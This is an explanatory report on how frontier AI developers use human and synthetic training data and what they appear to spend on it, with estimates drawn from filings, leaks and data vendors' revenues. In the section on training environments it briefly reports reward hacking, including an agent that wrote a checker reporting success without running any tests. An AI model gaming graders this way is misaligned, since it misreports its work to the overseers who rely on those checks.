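# What frontier AI developers spend on human data, and how much of their training data is synthetic

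## Where human and synthetic data enter the training of a model

Frontier AI developers, the companies whose models are at or near the highest current level of general capability, get data to train large language models in several ways. They license archives and collect text and code from the web. They pay people to write example answers, compare a model's replies, draw up grading criteria and design tasks. They also use existing models to generate training material. *Human data* is training or evaluation material that people are paid to produce, and *synthetic data* is material that a model has written, rewritten or labelled. Few frontier developers publish what they spend on human data or how much of their training data is synthetic. Estimates of both circulate, but estimates described in the same terms often measure different things.

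Companies usually give only a short account of how they train their models. On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) describes Claude Sonnet 5.5 as pretrained on "large, diverse datasets" and then given "substantial post-training". It says the training data included synthetic data from other models but does not give amounts. Open releases give much more detail. The K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026) documents six models from the Institute of Foundation Models at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, along with the pipelines that produced their data. The largest of the six is a good example to follow from start to finish. It shows where each kind of data enters training, but it is a poor guide to how much data companies buy, because an academic institute probably buys far less human labour than a commercial developer does.

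### From pre-training to release

Pre-training is the first and largest stage. The model learns to predict the next token in a text, where a token is about three quarters of an English word. Much of the text is web pages, source code and scientific papers written by people. Hardly any of them wrote it to train models or were paid by a developer, so this report does not count it as human data. Models generate other training text, such as solved maths problems, programming exercises and essays on set questions. Models also help sort the data. The K2 Team, for example, used automatic classifiers to score the quality of billions of web documents. The team's staff chose the mixture of data, and they rate reading randomly sampled documents among their most valuable practices.

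Mid-training continues the same prediction exercise on a smaller, more carefully chosen body of text with longer documents. At this stage, the K2 Team adds transcripts of agents, which are models that carry out tasks by running commands and using software. One of its pipelines starts from code changes that programmers submitted on GitHub, a site for sharing code. These records rarely include the programmers' reasoning, so a model invents the reasoning before each edit and also writes a task description and a closing summary. All the code in the finished document comes from the original record.

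Some sources don't treat mid-training as a separate stage. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides training into only pre-training and post-training, and the K2 Team prepares its mid-training and post-training data as one pool. A figure "for pre-training" may therefore include or exclude mid-training data.

Post-training teaches the model to follow instructions, reason and act as its developer wants. The K2 Team trained five specialist versions of its largest model, for search, office work, tool use, scientific reasoning and instruction following. It used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a checker scores the attempt, and training makes successful behaviour more likely. The team then merged the specialists into one model and finished with supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on worked examples, many of them written by other developers' models.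 Outside vendors supplied some of the research-level reasoning tasks. As a last step, the team trained two of the smaller models on pairs of better and worse outputs. It took these pairs from the models' own repetitive text, without a human judge choosing between them.

Evaluation runs alongside training and continues up to release, and commercial developers pay people for this work too. The system card for Claude Opus 4.8, which ConductAtlas quotes in its record of company policies, lists safety evaluation and adversarial testing among the jobs Anthropic gives to workers on data platforms. Some of what developers pay people to produce may never enter a training set.

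### What people make

A *demonstration* is an example answer for the model to imitate. For example, a paid writer might answer a user's request for a two-sentence note declining a wedding invitation, and the request and the note together become a training example. The classic case is *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), in which labellers wrote demonstrations and researchers fine-tuned the language model GPT-3 on them. Labellers then ranked the model's outputs, and the researchers used those rankings to train it further with reinforcement learning. Human judges preferred the resulting model, InstructGPT, to a version of GPT-3 with more than a hundred times as many parameters.

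A *preference comparison* takes less work. The worker sees two versions of the wedding note, one warm and one padded with a paragraph on etiquette, and picks the warm one. The developer stores the request, the chosen version and the rejected one as *preference data*. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that developers use comparisons because nobody can write down a formula for what people want from an answer.

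People cannot judge every answer that a model produces in training, so the developer uses the comparisons to train a *reward model*, a second model that gives any answer a single score, r. The link between scores and choices is a formula from Bradley and Terry (1952), which *Lecture 8* of the course that goes with Lambert's book sets out. For two answers A and B to the same request:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

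If the reward model scores A at 2 and B at 1, the formula gives 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or a 73% chance that a judge picks A. Only the gap matters, so scores of 12 and 11 would also give 73%. If the judge did pick A, training widens the gap a little. If the judge picked B, training moves the scores the other way, and by more, because the reward model had given that outcome only a 27% chance. After enough corrections, the scores can replace the judge during reinforcement learning, but they don't fully capture judges' preferences. According to the lecture, preferences shift with framing and drift during labelling, and on complicated answers they can run in a circle that no set of scores can reproduce, with A over B, B over C and C over A.

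A single click also gives little information about the quality of a ten-page piece of professional work. To grade such work, developers pay for *rubrics*, written lists of criteria that a person or, more often, a model uses to grade an answer. For a memo on whether a tenant can leave a flat early, a lawyer might award three points for finding the notice clause, one for calculating the leaving date correctly and one for plain language. A clear memo that finds the clause but gets the date wrong scores four out of five. Rubrics extend reinforcement learning to work that has no answer key, and *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) treats the ordinary right-or-wrong check as a rubric with one criterion. Experts now write rubrics as well as making comparisons. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of the method, describes research in which expert-written criteria replaced programmed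 checks altogether.

The Verge and New York Magazine interviewed more than 30 people who do this work for a feature, *You Could Be Next*, which appeared in Chinese as 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026). One of them, given the pseudonym Katya, joined a project at Mercor, a *data vendor*, which recruits and manages people to produce human data and sells the result to developers. Several hundred workers there made up questions that users might ask, wrote the ideal answer to each, and listed in detail what made the answer ideal. Each task took hours. Other interviewees graded rubrics, narrated their reasoning in the voice of a chatbot thinking aloud, or looked for requests that a model would fail. Each of Katya's tasks produced a prompt, a demonstration and a rubric, so even the vendor might struggle to say how much of its fee paid for each.

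A *reinforcement learning environment* is a simulated task, with an automatic or model-based grader, on which a model practises. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Training agents for real-world tasks with OpenEnv* (2026) gives the example of Calendar Gym, which the company Turing built. To schedule a meeting, an agent must work out which calendar to use, what it may change and what to do first, with only a partial view of other people's calendars. The K2 Team's coding environments have four parts: a code repository from before a change, an instruction describing the change, a sealed-off computer that runs the project's tests, and a checker that decides whether the agent succeeded. A usable checker must fail the original code and pass the known solution.

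Graders are the weak point of training environments. Epoch AI, a research organisation, interviewed people in the field and found that resistance to "reward hacking" was a leading measure of quality, because models find ways to satisfy a grader without doing the task. A similar problem arose when the K2 Team had an agent build both an environment and its checker. The agent often wrote a script that reported success without running any real tests.

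Environments for office work can take a lot of human labour to build. In what Mercor calls "world-building", lawyers, consultants or bankers role-play a team in their own profession and fill its mailboxes, calendars and shared folders with a hundred or more documents. One scenario involved an invented mining company that was considering a move into data centres. A separate team then uses the documents to write tasks that the model fails, along with new rubrics and ideal answers for them.

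### What models make

Some synthetic data is new text written by a model, which is usually given some material to start from. A model that repeatedly gets the same request for a programming exercise writes much the same one each time. To avoid this, the K2 Team had its model write each exercise from a programming concept, a snippet of real code for inspiration, and a random set of instructions about difficulty, setting and style.

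Rewritten web text stays closer to its source. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes how the data company DatologyAI rephrased web documents on a large scale to pre-train Arcee's models, alongside synthetic code and multilingual text. Here a model writes the sentences, but the facts mostly come from a human author. The synthetic share of a training set doesn't determine whether a rewritten page should count as new data or as a repeat of the original.

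To produce model-written answers, developers start with existing questions. The K2 Team took a large set of maths problems, most of them generated by formula, and had two models write out the reasoning and the solutions. It did not check most of the solutions against the correct answers. It argues that a wrong solution still contains thousands of tokens of valid steps, and that discarding it would reduce variety more than it would improve accuracy.

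Model-made labels are harder to classify. For each GitHub change, a model labelled the technical area, the type of change and the sort of reasoning it called for, but programmers had written the code. If being labelled by a model made a document synthetic, every web page that a classifier had scored for quality would count as synthetic, and the term would stop being useful. It makes more sense to count a label as synthetic data when the model in training learns from it, such as another model's choice between two answers, and not when it only helps staff decide which documents to keep.

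A model also produces text during reinforcement learning, when it attempts tasks. In the K2 Team's method, the model tries each task several times, and training favours the attempts that score above the group's average. The model writes the reasoning and commands in each attempt, and the tools it calls return the rest, which training skips over. Many developers would not think of these attempts as a dataset. But according to SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the AI industry, labs keep the logs of earlier runs and reuse them in stages such as mid-training, where they are synthetic data by any definition.

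The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that synthetic data is making post-training less labour-intensive. That is plausible for demonstrations, which a strong model can now write. But a developer can use more synthetic data without spending less on people. One expert's rubric can be used to grade thousands of model attempts, so a developer that pays experts for more rubrics also ends up with more synthetic data.

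### What "spending on data" covers

Spending on preference data is the narrowest figure in circulation, covering only what developers pay people to choose between answers. Spending on human data also includes demonstrations, rubrics, tasks, corrections and paid testing, so a developer could stop buying preference data and still spend heavily on human data.

Spending on data is a still broader category, because it includes material that nobody produced to train a model, such as a licensed newspaper archive. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, which European rules require, has separate entries for commercially licensed datasets, other private datasets from third parties, crawled pages, user data, synthetic data and physical texts that the company acquired. The earlier system card for Claude 4, quoted in Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*,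 also lists data from labelling services and paid contractors separately from data from the web, other third parties and users.

This widest category also includes the environments that labs buy. A simulated copy of a shopping site is software, but the tasks and rubrics that come with it may be human data, and the invoice may not list them separately. SemiAnalysis also says that labs buy such copies once and reuse them for later models, so one year's purchases may serve several years of training.

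Some data hardly appears in a developer's recorded spending on data. Anthropic may train on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, which serves some of the same purposes as preference data without a fee to a labeller. The expense of synthetic data is mainly for computing, and a developer may record it with its other computing expenses. An estimate of preference spending is therefore at best a lower limit on spending on human data, and total data spending is an upper limit.

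### Units and stages

A *synthetic share* is the part of a stated training set that is synthetic, and its size depends on what is counted. In an invented example, half of a developer's documents are synthetic and half come from the web. The web documents average 1,000 tokens and the model trains on them once, while the synthetic documents average 3,000 tokens and the model trains on them three times. The synthetic share is then 50% of the documents, 75% of the tokens in the set, and 90% of the tokens processed in training.

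| Unit | Web text | Synthetic text | Synthetic share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique tokens | 900 billion | 300 billion | 25% |
| Tokens seen in training | 900 billion | 900 billion | 50% |
| Examples (documents) | 900 million | 100 million | 10% |
| Dollars | $1 million | $3 million | 75% |

Which of these shares to use depends on the question. Unique tokens suit a question about how much text exists, and tokens seen suit a question about what shaped the model. Published shares change with the unit, which is not always stated with them. *K2-Horizon* warns that its token counts for public datasets describe the stock available for mixing, not the tokens the models were trained on. Documents that mix human and synthetic text also complicate the count. A GitHub record with model-written thoughts between blocks of human code is one synthetic example if the unit is documents, but only partly synthetic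 if the unit is tokens.

The synthetic share of training data depends as much on the training stage as on the unit of measurement. If post-training uses one token for every hundred in pre-training, a post-training set written entirely by models raises the synthetic share of the whole run by at most about one percentage point. The share can also vary widely within a single stage, depending on which data is used as the denominator. *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026), on a Korean and English model, gives a much higher synthetic share for its mid-training data as a whole than for the reasoning material in it. Token counts can also understate spending on human data, since a rubric that took a lawyer an afternoon to write is only a few hundred tokens long but can cost a noticeable sum.

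## What developers' accounts and investor documents show

It is hard to tell from company accounts what most frontier developers spend on data, because they either keep their accounts private or belong to very large public companies whose accounts cover many other businesses. The most useful accounts come from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on 26 October in order to sell shares to the public. Investors can sue over false statements in such a document, so its figures deserve more trust than leaked ones. However, the cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 17 November, carries the standard notice that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus". The figures for 2026 are also interim, and Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to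 $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, notes that the interim statements are unaudited.

### The ceiling in Anthropic's prospectus

In the first half of 2026 Anthropic had revenue of $16.286 billion and an operating loss of $693 million, which means that running the business cost $693 million more than it brought in. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives both figures along with the one in its title. Two steps of arithmetic turn them into an upper limit on data spending:

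Operating costs = $16.286 billion + $0.693 billion = $16.979 billion

Everything except compute = $16.979 billion − $8.945 billion = $8.034 billion

So about $8.0 billion had to cover staff, sales, rent, lawyers and data. (The loss of $80.7 billion that made headlines has no bearing on this. Nearly all of it came from changes in the accounting value of financial instruments, mainly because Anthropic itself had become more valuable.)

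The $8 billion figure is only an upper limit, and other figures from the filing lower it. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) puts stock-based pay for Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees at $2.2 billion for the half, none of which can have gone to data vendors. Anthropic also reports an adjusted operating income of $1.62 billion, which excludes stock-based pay and non-cash charitable gifts (Tully, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*). Adjusted costs were therefore about $14.7 billion, or $5.7 billion without compute.

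Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, gives the most detailed breakdown, listing $3.15 billion for personnel and $3.17 billion for sales, marketing and partnerships. That leaves about $1.7 billion of the $8.0 billion unitemized. Payments to data vendors would most naturally fall there, along with other expenses such as legal fees and office rent. However, Franzen doesn't state where Anthropic records those payments, and if the company treats contract labellers as personnel, some of the payments would be in the personnel figure instead.

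| Upper limit on data purchases, first half of 2026 | Amount | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| All operating costs except compute | $8.0 billion | Anthropic doesn't record data as compute and infrastructure |
| The same, without stock-based pay and non-cash gifts | $5.7 billion | Vendors receive cash, not shares |
| Costs outside compute, personnel and sales | $1.7 billion | Data purchases fall in the unnamed remainder |

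All three limits would fail if Anthropic recorded a large part of its data purchases under compute and infrastructure. It may do this for reinforcement learning environments, since a vendor may sell the simulated software together with the servers that run it. It almost certainly does this for synthetic data, whose main expense is computing time. The ceiling therefore applies only to data that Anthropic buys from people and companies, and excludes what it spends on generating training data with its own models.

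The calculation would also miss some spending on data if Anthropic recorded purchases as long-lived assets, because a company spreads the cost of an asset over several years' results. Anthropic's ordinary capital spending was $482 million for the half, which Tully found surprisingly small. Even if all of that had gone on data, which it surely didn't, the highest limit would rise only to $8.5 billion.

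The ceiling is more informative for 2025, when the company was much smaller, than for 2026. In the first half of 2025 Anthropic had revenue of $1.163 billion, an operating loss of $2.135 billion and compute costs of $2.334 billion. Its other costs were therefore $964 million, including $286 million of stock-based pay. If Anthropic had been buying data at a rate of $1 billion a year, half a year's purchases would have used up $500 million of the remaining $678 million. That would have left less than $200 million for cash salaries, sales, legal work and offices, which is probably too little for a frontier developer to run on. So Anthropic was probably spending well under $1 billion a year on data in early 2025, unless it recorded much of that spending as compute.

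No such argument works for 2026. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by an investment research firm, includes the nine-month totals from the amended filing, and these make it possible to work out each quarter:

| Period | Operating costs | Compute and infrastructure | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | $3.3 billion | $2.3 billion | $1.0 billion |
| First quarter of 2026 | $6.4 billion | $3.4 billion | $3.0 billion |
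| Second quarter of 2026 | $10.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $5.0 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $17.5 billion | $9.9 billion | $7.7 billion |

(Amounts may not add up exactly because of rounding.)

The last figure in the table overstates the growth. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) explains that third-quarter costs included $2 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' donations. Without those charges, costs other than compute came to about $5.7 billion, still several times what Anthropic spent on the same items in the whole first half of 2025. The accounts don't show whether data purchases grew just as fast or stayed flat while the company hired and advertised.

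### Whether data has a line of its own

Franzen, Nolan and Sacra all go through the costs in the filing, and none gives an amount for data. This is weak evidence that the filing has no such amount, because a summary for investors concentrates on the largest items and Tully counts more than 400 pages in the prospectus. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the filing closely under 35 headings, which include computing capacity and staff but not training data. However, Mowshowitz skips passages that seem technical or routine, which would include a note on how the company accounts for data licences.

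The filing's figure for future commitments doesn't show how much Anthropic will spend on data either. In the amended version of 2 November, Anthropic put its purchase commitments and leases at about $895.4 billion, "substantially all of which is related to compute and infrastructure". If "substantially all" meant 99%, the other 1% would be about $9 billion, more than Anthropic spent on everything but compute in the first half of the year. The commitment to Google's cloud alone rose by $6.8 billion between the first version of the filing and the amendment a week later, four times the unnamed $1.7 billion that probably includes data purchases. Even a very large data contract would barely change the total. A company may also buy data through short orders that it can cancel, which might never count as commitments.

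The accounts show that Anthropic spends much less on data than on compute, at least if it records data spending in the unnamed remainder of its costs, since that whole remainder is less than a fifth of the compute bill. Data can still decide how good a model is, even when it is a small part of total costs. A few pages of rubrics, for example, may determine the quality of a model's legal work.

### The reported billion for environments

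The Information, a technology news site, reported in 2025 that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending $1 billion on reinforcement learning environments over the following year. Other articles have repeated the figure often enough that it can look like a known budget, but a reported discussion doesn't establish that Anthropic committed or spent the money.

Figures in Anthropic's prospectus put its spending on everything except compute at an annual rate of about $1.9 billion in early 2025, so buying $1 billion of environments would have increased that spending by more than half. A year later the same purchase would have been easy to afford, since $1 billion is about 6% of the roughly $15.7 billion Anthropic spent outside compute in the first nine months of 2026. Its stock-based pay in the first half of 2026 alone was more than double the reported $1 billion.

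Anthropic could therefore have afforded the purchase, but the accounts don't show that it made it. They are equally consistent with the company having spent $200 million on environments, or $2 billion. Anthropic could also have built many of the environments itself, in which case the cost would appear mostly as its own engineers' pay. Even a confirmed $1 billion would be only an upper limit on what it spent on human data through those purchases, because part of an environment's price is for software.

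### OpenAI's leaked accounts

Press reports based on leaked figures say OpenAI spent about $34 billion in 2025, including about $19 billion on research and development. If OpenAI counts data as research, it spent at most about $19 billion on data that year. This limit is much looser than the one for Anthropic, because research and development at an AI company includes the computing power used to train models and run experiments. Without knowing how much of the $19 billion went to computing power, nobody can repeat the subtraction that worked for Anthropic.

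How far leaked accounts can be trusted depends partly on who leaked them and why, which readers seldom know. Anthropic's filing allows a rare comparison between a leak and the published result. In late October, Mowshowitz used third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion and an adjusted operating margin of 11%, a figure taken from Bloomberg. The amended filing a few days later showed revenue of $16.956 billion and, as Nolan reports, an adjusted margin of 15%. The earlier revenue figure was within 1% of the filed one, but the difference in margin amounts to roughly $700 million. The two margins may exclude different costs, so both could be right. But an outsider who estimated a small item such as data spending by subtracting one leaked figure from another could easily be off by more than the item itself.

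This problem is worse for OpenAI's accounts. Even if the leaked figure of $34 billion is accurate to the nearest billion, which would be precise for a leak, the true figure could be up to half a billion dollars higher or lower.

### OpenAI's forecasts of data costs

The most direct figures for any frontier developer's data spending are OpenAI's internal forecasts, as reported by The Information. In an early set of forecasts, OpenAI expected to spend about $500 million a year on data, and less in later years. By September 2025, it expected to spend about $1 billion that year, rising to about $8 billion a year by 2030.

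The early forecast had data costs falling between 2025 and 2030, while the later one has them rising. The early forecast implied a total of less than $3 billion for the six years, which is what costs would have come to at a steady $500 million a year. The later forecast implies a total of about $22 billion if costs grow at a constant rate, which would be about 52% a year. For 2030 alone, the later figure is at least sixteen times the earlier one.

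Several things could explain the change. "Data" may have covered more in the later forecast. A budget for news archives and simple comparisons might well shrink, while one that also covered expert-written rubrics and environments would not. OpenAI may also have changed its mind about how it would train models. It may have expected to need fewer labellers, but as reinforcement learning on realistic tasks became a larger part of training, it would have needed lawyers, programmers and scientists to design and check the tasks. Or OpenAI may simply have had more money by the later forecast, and so could plan to buy more of everything. If the definition changed, the two forecasts can't be compared. If the training method changed, the early forecast was a reasonable guess that new research made outdated, and the same could happen to the forecast for 2030.

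Whichever explanation is right, an internal forecast is evidence of what a company planned at one moment, not of what it later spent. The early forecast was a real document from the best-informed source, but OpenAI itself abandoned the view that demand for human data was about to decline.

How far ahead a forecast extends matters more than how old it is. Anthropic's second quarter of 2026 shows how accurate a short-range forecast can be. Augment's *Deep Dive*, an investment firm's newsletter that draws on the Wall Street Journal, reports that Anthropic forecast revenue of $10.9 billion and an operating profit of $559 million for the quarter. The forecast was already public in early June, when two of the quarter's three months were over. The filing later showed revenue of $11.555 billion, 6% above the forecast, and a profit of $974 million, 74% above it. The forecast implied costs of $10.3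 billion, within about 2% of the actual $10.6 billion. Anthropic predicted its spending quite well and its revenue less well. The percentage error was much larger for profit because profit was a small difference between two large numbers.

OpenAI's figure of $1 billion for 2025 is credible because, by September, about two-thirds of the year had passed and the company would have signed many of the contracts for the rest. The same document's figure of $8 billion for 2030 has no such support. It depends on how OpenAI will train models then, what experts will charge, how much of their work models will have taken over, and whether OpenAI will have the money. Eight billion dollars is almost a quarter of everything the company reportedly spent in 2025.

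The $1 billion forecast for 2025 is about 3% of OpenAI's total spending that year, as reported in the leaked accounts, and about 5% of its research and development spending. If Anthropic had spent the same 3% of its operating costs on data in the first half of 2026, that would have been about $500 million, well below the lowest of the three limits above. An outsider therefore couldn't detect a data budget of OpenAI's proportions in Anthropic's accounts. The $500 million isn't an estimate of what Anthropic spent, because the companies and years differ, and the 3% comes from dividing a forecast by a leaked figure.

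### Google, Meta and xAI

Google's and Meta's audited accounts are almost useless for estimating what they spend on data. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported $49.3 billion of research and development spending in its annual report for 2024, and Meta reported $43.9 billion. These totals cover work on search, advertising, phones, headsets and much else, so they give only a very loose upper limit on data spending.

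Reuters, citing an unnamed source, reported in June 2025 that Google had planned to pay Scale AI, a data vendor, about $200 million that year for human-labelled training data. That would be about 0.4% of Alphabet's research and development spending in 2024. Google's whole budget for human data may have been much larger, since the figure covers only one supplier. The plan was already in doubt when Reuters reported it, because Google was preparing to leave Scale.

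The reason for leaving was that Meta had just agreed to invest $14.3 billion in Scale for a 49% stake. Most of what Meta bought was a share in a business, so the $14.3 billion should not be counted as spending on data, though it is sometimes mentioned alongside data budgets. It does show how much Meta would pay for a close relationship with a vendor and the services of its chief executive.

xAI, which develops the Grok models, is part of SpaceX, and SpaceX published a prospectus of its own in 2026. A ceiling calculated from it would be harder to interpret than Anthropic's. Anthropic has mostly rented its computers, so their cost appears each quarter as an expense that an outsider can subtract. Tully contrasts Anthropic's tiny capital spending with SpaceX's, which is growing fast. A company that buys its computers spreads their cost over several years, and its operating costs in any one year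 then give a poor picture of what it paid for computing. Subtracting them would leave a remainder that mixed data with rockets, satellites and staff.

### How much weight each figure can bear

The figures can be ranked by how well someone has checked them. Audited annual accounts come first, followed by the interim accounts in a prospectus, which are unaudited but for which the company is legally responsible. Leaked accounts come third, because they may be copies of the same kind of document, but readers can't see the definitions or the missing pages. Forecasts come next, with those for a year that is nearly over ranking well above those for 2030. Reports of what executives discussed come last.

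| Kind of evidence | Example | What it establishes about data spending |
|---|---|---|
| Audited accounts | Alphabet, $49.3 billion of research and development in 2024 | A ceiling far too high to be useful |
| Interim accounts in a prospectus | Anthropic, $8.0 billion outside compute in the first half of 2026 | A ceiling, if data isn't recorded as compute |
| Leaked accounts | OpenAI, about $19 billion of research and development in 2025 | A ceiling, if data counts as research |
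| Forecast for the current year | OpenAI, about $1 billion for data in 2025 | A probable amount, with an uncertain definition |
| Forecast for a distant year | OpenAI, about $8 billion for data in 2030 | A plan that may change |
| Reported discussions | Anthropic, $1 billion for environments | An amount that executives considered |

The audited figures hardly concern data, and nobody outside the companies can check the figures that concern it most directly. Finding the same figure in two articles doesn't always confirm it. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* has the same $10.9 billion revenue forecast as Augment's newsletter, but both were passing on what Anthropic had told investors. OpenAI's data forecasts and Anthropic's billion dollars for environments have been repeated in many articles but likewise go back to one news outlet.

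Filed accounts can rule out a rumour but can't confirm one. They very nearly rule out any claim that Anthropic was buying $1 billion of data a year in early 2025. For 2026, Anthropic's accounts are consistent with data budgets that differ by a factor of ten or more. The best figure for what a frontier developer pays is still OpenAI's forecast of about $1 billion for 2025.

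## What data vendors' revenues imply

What a developer pays a data vendor is revenue for that vendor, so vendors' revenues are a second way to estimate spending that developers don't report. If a vendor takes in $600 million in a year, no single customer can have paid it more than about that much. All vendors' sales to model developers add up to what developers as a group paid outside firms. That total is less than their full spending on human data, because developers also employ people directly.

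### Mercor's first half of 2026

Mercor's figures are the best for any vendor, because The Information saw the company's financial documents. They show gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from makers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products run:

Sales to model developers = $614 million × 0.91 = $559 million

Mercor's customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but also newer labs such as Reflection AI and Thinking Machines Lab, so the $559 million is an upper limit on what frontier developers paid Mercor in those six months. Mercor paid about two thirds of its revenue, or roughly $409 million, to contractors and kept about $205 million for its own costs and profit.

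Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 70% higher than in all of 2025, so its 2025 revenue was $361 million and its growth on the first half of 2025 was well above 70%. The Information describes revenue as "up 70% from all of last year", and Sacra's *Mercor* also compares the half with the full year. Another account of the same documents, 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂*, reports that revenue rose 70% on the year before and also that the half exceeded the whole of 2025. If the 70% were growth on the first half of 2025, Mercor would have taken $361 million in that half and less than $253 million in the next. A fall of at least 30% is unlikely, because customers were leaving its rival Scale AI at the time.

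OpenAI expected to spend about $1 billion on data in 2025. Given Mercor's corrected figure, at least $639 million of that would have gone elsewhere even if OpenAI had been its only customer that year.

The revenue figure most often cited for Mercor is a *run rate*, one month's or quarter's revenue scaled up to a year. According to *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation* (Riley, 2026), chief executive Brendan Foody posted in July that annualized revenue had passed $2 billion in June. That implies about $167 million in June, compared with an average of $89 million in the other five months of the half. *揭秘Mercor* (周, 2026) reports that Mercor disclosed in May that it was paying contractors more than $14 million a week. That is close to two thirds of the half's average weekly revenue, which is $15.7 million. At $2 billion a year, two thirds of revenue would be nearly $26 million a week. Either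 Mercor grew very sharply in June, or it used a generous measure of that month's revenue.

Lazarus (2026), in *AI unicorn Mercor acquires Deeptune after founder Brendan Foody backed the startup*, calls the $2 billion "annual recurring revenue", a term that normally describes subscriptions. Mercor's work is much less steady than a subscription business. Contractors told Forbes that a project for Meta with more than 5,000 people in its chat group ended suddenly in November 2025. (Mercor disputes the coverage, and Foody says recruits knew the work was temporary.) Dina (2026), in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*, describes how Mercor then lost its business with Meta in spring 2026 because of a data breach. Sales still recovered. Sacra estimates a run rate of $3 billion at the end of October, above the $2.8 billion that Mercor had forecast for the end of the year.

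### The other vendors

Surge AI's revenue is harder to track because the company has never taken outside investment and so has had little reason to publish accounts. Contrary Research, the research arm of a venture capital firm, puts its 2024 revenue at $1.2 billion and found nothing more recent from the company. Sacra's *Surge AI* gives $1.2 billion as annualized revenue in 2024, which would make actual sales for the year lower, and attributes the growth mainly to about a dozen frontier labs. The only figure for 2025 is $1.4 billion, from Moreau (2026), *Edwin Chen’s Surge AI Helps Tech Giants Pursue AGI*, a short profile that gives no source for the number.

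Scale AI was the best-known vendor until Surge overtook it, as *The Little-Known Startup That Has Surged Past Scale AI* (Palazzolo and Weinberg) reported after Meta invested in Scale in June 2025. Scale's revenue was $870 million in 2024. Contrary Research reports that OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI ended their contracts with Scale after Meta's investment, presumably because they didn't want a competitor's partner to see what they were training their models to do. No later revenue figure has come out, so Scale's current sales to developers could be small, or still large if Meta buys a lot from it.

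Several recruiting companies have started selling training data. Handshake, which began as a job site for students, entered the business in 2025 and reached $1 billion in gross annualized revenue from it in 2026. By August, micro1 had a run rate of $500 million, up from $100 million eight months earlier. Turing, which used to place software engineers with companies, reports about $300 million a year. Prime Intellect, which builds reinforcement learning environments, has passed $100 million.

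The other vendors' revenues are only estimates, and these differ a lot. Latka, a database of software companies' revenues, lists $410 million for Invisible and $375 million for Snorkel AI. Its figure for micro1, $1 billion, is twice Contrary Research's. It lists $72 million for Prolific, while *Surge AI revenue, growth, and valuation* (Asplund, 2026) lists $350 million. Those two figures differ by a factor of almost five, so neither source deserves much trust on the other companies.

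### What Chinese developers buy

US data-labelling firms also sell to Chinese labs, and Forbes reported in August 2026 that the six largest labs spend about $500 million a year with them. Roko's Basilisk, a newsletter, traces the estimate to two data-labelling entrepreneurs, who relied on what executives at Tencent and ByteDance had told them about the size of the market. Those executives may have been guessing what the other four labs spend. The estimate also covers data labelling in general, and EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* notes that Forbes gave no separate amount for environments.

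Vendors' own figures account for only part of it. Mercor got about 2% of its second-quarter revenue from Chinese labs, which is $40 million a year even at the June run rate. AfterQuery, another vendor, gets at least $50 million a year from Chinese customers. That leaves about $410 million for Surge, Turing and other vendors. They could earn that much, since the newsletter ChinaTalk has named nine American companies in connection with such work, but the public evidence falls far short of showing that they do.

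Evidence from the buyers' side is mixed. Nathan Lambert visited several Chinese labs in spring 2026 and reported that they prefer to build their reinforcement learning data themselves, according to bayesiansapien's *Lambert* (2026), a summary of his essay. 虎嗅网's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a November article on a Chinese technology site, reported that ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had increased their outside purchases during the year and that DeepSeek had a dedicated data buyer, while Kimi's developer rarely bought anything. Some of this spending goes to new Chinese vendors such as UniPat, so a lab's total purchases could be well above what it pays American firms. Mercor appears to expect the demand to last. Osawa's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that the company plans to open an office in Asia in 2027, partly to win Chinese model developers as clients.

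The vendors' revenues already include the $500 million, so adding it to an industry total would count it twice. An estimate of what Western developers alone pay would exclude it.

### A low and a high total for 2026

The low total includes only vendors with a reasonably credible revenue figure and interprets each figure cautiously. Doubling Mercor's first-half revenue gives $1.23 billion, which is 61% of its June run rate. Handshake and micro1 have published only run rates, so the low total counts 61% of each. It keeps Surge at its 2024 revenue and Turing at its reported $300 million. It counts Scale as zero, which is surely too low. It also assumes that every vendor gets 91% of its revenue from model developers, as Mercor does.

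The high total uses the largest available figure for each vendor, at full run rate, and treats every customer as a model developer. Surge's last figures are so old that the total instead assumes it has kept up with Mercor and also sells $3 billion a year.

| Vendor | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Mercor | $1.23 billion | $3.00 billion |
| Surge AI | $1.20 billion | $3.00 billion |
| Handshake | $0.61 billion | $1.00 billion |
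| micro1 | $0.31 billion | $1.00 billion |
| Turing | $0.30 billion | $0.30 billion |
| Scale AI | nothing | $0.87 billion |
| Invisible, Snorkel AI, Prolific, Prime Intellect and AfterQuery | nothing | $1.29 billion |
| Sum | $3.65 billion | $10.46 billion |
| Share from model developers | 91% | 100% |
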